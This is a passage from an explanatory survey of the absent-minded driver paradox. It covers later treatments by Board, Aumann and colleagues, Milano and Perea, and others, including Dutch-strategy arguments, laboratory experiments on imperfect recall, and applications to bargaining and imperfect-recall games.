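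They apply this to the original driver. He gets the same message at both intersections, that he is at a crossing. But at the second he has already received that message once and chosen to continue, so a driver with perfect memory could tell the two apart. A driver who retains only the latest message cannot, and this is the standard absent-minded driver. Absentmindedness is then a trait of the driver, not of the road. Changing the road could still help him, since if the exits were numbered, he would need only the latest message to know where he was.

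Battigalli and Generoso prove that some combination of messages and memory can produce any partitional information structure, including those with absentmindedness. Their approach also covers cases that ordinary information sets cannot represent. The 2022 version of the paper gives the examples of a player who rules out what actually happened and a player who cannot correctly distinguish similar histories. The approach can easily represent the partly confused driver too. His experience at the first intersection is consistent only with being there, while what he remembers at the second is consistent with being at either one.

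Confusing similar situations is a common mistake, and it can cause a larger loss than the pattern in the table. Suppose the driver at the three exits confuses each exit with its immediate neighbours. At exits 1 and 3 he considers two exits possible, as before, and leaves. At exit 2 he considers all three possible, so leaving seems worth −1/3 and he stays on. He therefore leaves at both bad exits and stays on at the good one, for an average loss of 4/3.

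Separating messages from memory shows where an agent's confusion comes from, but not whether he should be able to correct it. A driver who knew how his own memory worked could still draw the missing inference.

### Board's work on information and belief

Board questioned the standard treatment of information in other work from the same period. In *The Deception of the Greeks* (2002), which the driver paper cites, Board argues that the usual model of games played over time leaves no room for deception, and uses examples from ancient Greece and modern Wall Street to show how to generalise the model. In *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology*, Board explains that the usual model is restrictive because the information players receive is always true and, if they have perfect recall, each new piece implies everything they learned before.

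*Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (2004) develops a formal language for belief and belief revision. It can express statements such as "she believes it will rain" and "she would believe it will rain on learning that the barometer has fallen". To decide whether such statements are true, Board ranks possible worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. She believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds. When she learns something, she believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where it is true. Board also considers axioms under which agents have complete insight into their own beliefs and how they would revise them. These axioms imply that agents can recall what they used to believe, which he notes is inappropriate for the absent-minded driver.

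The 2004 version cites the driver paper, but the driver paper's abstract does not mention the formal language, and there is no clear evidence that Board used it there. The language would not have been enough by itself, because it describes what an agent believes or considers possible but not how probable he thinks it is. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the expected payoffs that action-optimality depends on. It also cannot express what someone believes after learning one thing and then another. Board argues that this second limitation does little harm in games with perfect recall, where a player's latest information already includes everything he learned earlier. But the driver's latest information is only that he is at an intersection, not whether he has already passed one.

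## Whether reaching an exit is news, and what people do there

The driver in the original problem changes his beliefs on the road even though everything happens as he expected. Later writers disagree about whether he has learned anything that could justify the change and whether the change gives him a reason to abandon his plan.

### A passenger with nothing to decide

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues separate the change in belief from the choice by replacing the driver with a passenger who does not control the car. At each of two intersections, the car exits with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues. Like the driver, the passenger cannot tell the intersections apart.

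At the start, he gives the car a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the road. At an intersection, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, because the car always reaches the first but reaches the second only half the time. He now puts the chance of reaching the end at (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3. His probability has risen even though he has received no new information, since he already knew he would come to an intersection.

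Suppose that at the start and at every intersection someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start he expects to lose $5, so he refuses. At an intersection he expects to gain $3.33, so he buys. He refuses at the start even though he knows he will soon want a ticket, because a ticket is worth only $25 both there and at the first intersection. At the second intersection it is worth $50. He can't tell the intersections apart, so he can't buy only at the second, but he still gains by buying at each one he reaches. Half the time he loses $30 on one ticket, a quarter of the time he loses $60 on two, and a quarter of the time he makes $140, for an average gain of $5 per journey.

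Aumann and colleagues conclude that the passenger's change of mind has nothing to do with the driver's. The driver's problem is whether he does at an intersection what he planned to do there. The passenger buys at intersections, as he would have planned to, and acts differently only at the start.

A second example has forgetting but no absentmindedness. The passenger initially thinks he has a 1/3 probability of reaching a certain destination, and he is sure to revise this to 1/2. This happens if, for instance, there are three equally likely routes and only the third leads to the destination. The first route passes one landmark, the second passes a different one, and the third passes both. If he forgets the first landmark he sees before he reaches the second, then at either landmark he thinks he is equally likely to be on the third route or on the other route that passes it.

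### Should beliefs change without news?

Baratgin and Walliser's *Sleeping Beauty and the Absent-Minded Driver* (2010) contains a principle they call "no news, no change", under which a person should revise his beliefs only if he learns something relevant. Sleeping Beauty knows that experimenters will wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that she will forget the first waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. Others say 1/3, because only a third of such wakings follow heads.

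If seeing an intersection is not news, the passenger should keep giving the end of the road a probability of 1/4. He would then refuse every ticket and miss the $5 average gain. Like the money pump against Z-consistency, this loss will not persuade someone who thinks we should form beliefs by counting journeys.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver evaluates his plan differently on the road, but denies that this is a reason to drop the plan. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), he attributes the new evaluation to the information that circumstances have changed, although the driver expected the change all along. In the bar the driver can still carry out a strategy at both exits, but on the road he may already have passed the first and so may no longer be able to carry it out in full. Rabinowicz calls the danger of inconsistency "only apparent" and says his diagnosis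 is close to that of Aumann and colleagues.

Halpern and Pass (2016) instead require the driver to believe he is at the first exit, whatever his plan. His decision there is then the same as in the bar, so the conflict cannot arise. Milano and Perea object that this removes the uncertainty that made the problem interesting.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2015) treats the driver as uncertain about his own conduct as well as his location. By Milano and Perea's account, Schwarz's driver considers three possibilities: he is at the first exit and would continue at the second, he is at the first and would leave at the second, or he is already at the second. Without a randomising device, a driver who follows causal decision theory finds continuing less attractive the more confident he is that he continues. He may end up undecided, with a probability of continuing at which both actions look equally good. This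 probability is 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether Schwarz imposes a uniformity condition.

Under evidential decision theory, the same driver should continue. Leaving would be evidence that he always leaves, which would put him at the first exit with a payoff of 0, while continuing would be evidence that he always continues, which pays 1. If he can use a biased coin, causal decision theory again tells him to continue with probability 2/3. The evidential answer depends on whether he forms beliefs like those who answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty or those who answer 1/3.

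### Noticing an exit

Milano and Perea reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing and offer two models of what he learns. In the first model, being absentminded at an exit means driving past it, whatever the plan, and then forgetting it. Before he sets out, the driver considers four possibilities: he will be absentminded at neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both.

If he plans to continue, he always ends up at the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he plans to leave, he gets home, for a payoff of 4, when he is absentminded only at the first exit. He reaches the motel when he is absentminded at both exits, and otherwise he leaves at the first exit for a payoff of 0. Let x be the probability that he is absentminded only at the first exit and y the probability that he is absentminded at both. Leaving is the better plan if 4x + y is greater than 1.

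When he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absentminded at both exits. Leaving is now worth 4x/(1 − y), which is greater than 1 under exactly the same condition. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.1, leaving is worth 1.3 in the bar and 1.33 at the exit, and continuing is worth 1 in both places. Noticing the exit cannot change his decision, because both plans would have taken him to the motel if he had been absentminded at both exits.

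This removes the conflict but changes the problem. The original driver sees every exit but cannot tell which one he is at, while this driver fails to see some of them. The model also gives him a single instruction for the whole road, so even if he is absentminded at neither exit, he cannot continue at the first, remember it, and leave at the second for a payoff of 4.

### Six possibilities at an exit

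Milano and Perea's second model keeps the original problem. The driver may end up at the motel, at home or in the disastrous area. The time may be when he reaches the first exit, or later, when he has reached the second exit or is already on his way into the disastrous area. This gives six combinations of outcome and time, with the two times equally likely within each outcome. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out the combination in which it is the later time and he has already left at the first exit.

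If he continues with probability p, the disastrous area has a probability of 1 − p, and he rules out half of that. The remaining combinations have a total probability of (1 + p)/2. Dividing the planning payoff by this total gives the expected payoff at an exit:

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

This expected payoff is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is 1.67, compared with 1.6 under the original plan. Unlike in Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the driver's belief about his position changes with the rule he considers, because he assumes he has been using that rule all along.

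The improvement arises partly because the formula measures payoff per arrival at an exit, not per journey. Over 300 journeys, the 2/3 plan yields a total payoff of 400, and the driver arrives at an exit 500 times. Under the 0.53 rule, the total payoff is only about 383, and he arrives about 458 times. His payoff per journey is lower, but his payoff per arrival is higher because arrivals fall by a larger proportion than the payoff.

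The different answers follow from two choices: whether the driver thinks he is changing his action only here or at both exits, and whether he counts arrivals or journeys when forming beliefs. For the original payoffs, the rule he would not want to change is:

| What he takes himself to change | Consistent beliefs (count arrivals) | Z-consistency (count journeys) |
|---|---|---|
| Only his action here | 2/3 | 0.74 |
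| His action at both exits | 0.53 | 2/3 |

The driver has no reason to change his plan in two of the four cases. Counting arrivals suits a driver who changes one action at a time, since each arrival is a separate occasion to act. If he changes his action at both exits together, this method counts that one change twice on every journey that continues past the first exit.

It is also doubtful that the driver learns what the model assumes he learns. In the bar he knows what time it is, so he gives zero probability to already being on the wrong road. That probability comes from imagining a random moment on a journey that has not begun. Milano and Perea acknowledge that the answer returns to 2/3 if, on journeys that end in the disastrous area, the driver is always at the earlier time. They reject this because they think it would expose him to a sure loss.

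### A loss whichever way he drives

Their argument uses a Dutch strategy, a set of bets that a person accepts at different times and that together guarantee a loss. The bets are on whether the driver ends up somewhere safe, either at home or at the motel. In the bar, the driver gives this a probability of 2/3 under the 2/3 plan. Suppose he still gives it a probability of 2/3 when he sees an exit.

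In the bar, a bookmaker offers the driver a bet that wins $1.50 if he ends up safe and loses $2.50 if he does not. At every exit, the bookmaker offers another bet that loses $1 if he ends up safe and wins $2.10 if he does not. If the driver thinks he has a 2/3 probability of ending up safe, each bet looks favourable, so he accepts them all. He loses 50 cents if he ends up safe, because he has taken the second bet twice, and 40 cents if he ends up in the disastrous area, because he has taken it once.

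Milano and Perea prove that he is immune to every scheme of this kind if and only if his odds of ending up safe are twice as high at an exit as in the bar. If the odds are two to one in the bar, they must be four to one at an exit, a probability of 0.8. Updating in their second model produces this probability.

This is a good argument for changing his beliefs, but it does not support the 0.53 rule. A driver with consistent beliefs who keeps to the 2/3 plan also assigns probability 0.8 to ending up safe. He assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, where he has a 2/3 chance of ending up safe, and 2/5 to being at the second, where he is safe whatever he does. Milano and Perea say that committing to the 2/3 plan would leave him open to a Dutch strategy, but by their own theorem this happens only if he also fails to update his beliefs.

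They still call the move from 2/3 to 0.53 time-consistent, because they hold that the driver has learned something and updated on it correctly. Piccione and Rubinstein use the term differently, and by their formula a driver who had been using 0.53 would want to switch to about 0.40.

Milano and Perea also draw the unusual conclusion that the driver cannot rationally commit to either 2/3 or 0.53. If he commits to 2/3, he will regret it on the road, and if he commits to 0.53, he is choosing what now looks like the worse rule. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to become irrational, but the driver expects to be rational at the exit and still disagree with his present self. They say that a driver who must choose in advance and cannot change his mind, and so is in effect a passenger, should choose 2/3.

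A person should normally defer to the beliefs he expects to hold later, provided he expects to be rational and better informed then. Milano and Perea explain that this fails here because "later" could mean the first exit or the second, and the driver will not recognise either when he gets there. This gives him a reason not to adopt his later beliefs while still in the bar, but not a reason to avoid commitment. Continuing with probability 0.53 instead of 2/3 lowers his average payoff from 1.33 to 1.28 per journey, and the regret he avoids comes from counting by arrivals.

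### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller's *Absent-Minded Drivers in the Lab* (2002) tested Gilboa's version, which has two players in place of one driver, so the experimenters did not need to make anyone forget. According to Deck and Sarangi, players paired at random came close to the equilibrium in which both randomise. Those who kept the same partner learned to coordinate, with one always exiting and the other always staying, which a single driver cannot do.

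Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real absentmindedness by dividing people's attention. Their 54 participants had five seconds to choose "exit" or "stay" each time they saw a road map, while also matching letters for ten cents each. Every map appeared twice, with other maps in between. The first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later memory test, participants correctly identified an average of 7.53 out of 14 maps, compared with 7 expected from guessing. Deck and Sarangi call this no better than guessing, although one of their two statistical tests found a small but significant difference. Finally, with no time limit, participants chose a single action for both exits on each of four maps.

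On one map, the payoffs were 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, each 1 higher than in the driver's problem. On this map, 65% took the first exit, and only 22% stayed to the end. Fifty-four percent planned to stay but took the first exit when they had to act. Deck and Sarangi conclude that many participants were caught in the paradox.

The design makes this hard to establish. Participants could not randomise when planning, so their best choice was to stay, but they could when acting, and the best rule then was to exit a third of the time. Someone who followed the best rule at each stage would have reached the planned destination on only 4/9 (44%) of journeys. The actual figure was 24%, so the gap is about 20 percentage points, not the 76 that a comparison with perfect agreement would suggest. Participants also planned last and without time pressure, and even then only half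 of them made the best choice on all four maps.

A more serious difficulty comes from a map that paid 2 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 4 for staying on the road past both. Staying is both the best plan and the best action there, so the theory predicts no conflict between them. Yet 64% took the first exit, and only 30% ended up where they had planned, about the same as on the maps with a paradox. Deck and Sarangi call this result perplexing. Something other than a conflict between plan and action must have caused some of the exits, perhaps the attraction of the 5 at the second exit.

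The choices also bear on whether a driver's present action is evidence about his other one. On the map closest to the original problem, about 73% of participants made the same choice both times. If the two choices had been independent, with a 65% chance of exiting each time, about 55% would have done so. Some people seem to have been more inclined to exit than others, so an observer who saw one choice could have learned something about the other. Deck and Sarangi published the study in 2009 under the more general title *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*.

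Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, asked participants for their strategies separately at a planning stage and an action stage. They found systematic inconsistencies across ten sets of payoffs and four variations of the experiment. Their 2010 working paper describes creating absentmindedness either by overloading participants' memories or by randomly matching their decisions to decision points, so that they could not know which point a decision would apply to. The inconsistency appeared with both methods, so overloaded memory alone is unlikely to explain it.

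Together, these experiments are good evidence that people's actions differ from their plans when they do not know where they are in a sequence and have not committed themselves. The experiments cannot show which choice is rational. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics classifies the 1997 papers by whether there is a planning stage before the journey and whether a person can control at one time what he will do later. An experimenter decides whether to include a planning stage. Participants' choices might reveal whether they believe they have such control, but that belief could be wrong.

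### Planning and acting in recent work

Wittbrodt (2025), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, applies the problem to a negotiation with a deadline. In each round a proposer offers either the deal it prefers or the one the respondent prefers, and both get nothing if the deadline passes without agreement. The respondent cannot tell which round it is. With perfect recall, the respondent would accept anything in the last round, so the proposer would never have to concede. An absentminded respondent may turn down a bad offer even in the last round, which gives the proposer a reason to improve it.

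A two-round example shows that the same rule can be optimal both when the respondent plans and when the respondent acts. Suppose each side gets 2 from its preferred deal and 1 from the other, and neither minds waiting. In one equilibrium, the proposer makes the bad offer in the first round and makes each offer with probability 1/2 in the second. The respondent accepts the bad offer half the time. On receiving it, the respondent believes with probability 4/5 that it is the first round. Accepting yields 1. Rejecting yields 1.25 in the first round and 0 in the second, for an expected value of 1, so the respondent is indifferent. Accepting half the time is also the best rule the respondent could have chosen before the talks began.

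Wittbrodt proves that this agreement is general in the basic model. A pair of strategies can be an equilibrium when the respondent controls only the present reply if and only if it can be one when the respondent commits to a rule in advance. This is stronger than the result for the driver, where a poor rule can sometimes be action-optimal. Wittbrodt therefore does not need to assume that the respondent forgets anything. A negotiating committee with a single fixed mandate for every round would behave the same way.

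In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues consider whether an agent should judge a change by its effect from the start or from the agent's present position. They choose the start for AI and team agents, even when such an agent controls only its present action, partly for a technical reason. Payoffs judged from the present position are fractions, as in the formula that gives 0.53, and the denominator can be zero at an information set the agent never reaches. Payoffs judged from the start are polynomials, like the driver's 4p − 3p². In their 2026 benchmarks, they describe a strong equivalence between planning under imperfect recall and maximising such polynomials.

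### The reception of Board's counterexample

Almost none of this work discusses Board's results. The economics index IDEAS lists only four works that cite the paper, counting different versions of the same work once: Board's own *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology*, Baratgin and Walliser's article, and the experiments by Deck and Sarangi and by Levati and colleagues. Deck and Sarangi mention Board only in a list of other discussions of the paradox. Milano and Perea do not discuss the counterexample in their review of earlier solutions. Wittbrodt's theorem concerns a respondent with ordinary, partitional information.

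The experiments do not test it either. Deck and Sarangi's participants could tell that they were at a first exit only at the very beginning, when every map had to be new, so the researchers kept the maps that mattered most out of the first five rounds. To test a driver like the partly confused one, an experimenter would have to make the first exit easy to recognise and then see whether participants at the second realise that they would have recognised the first.
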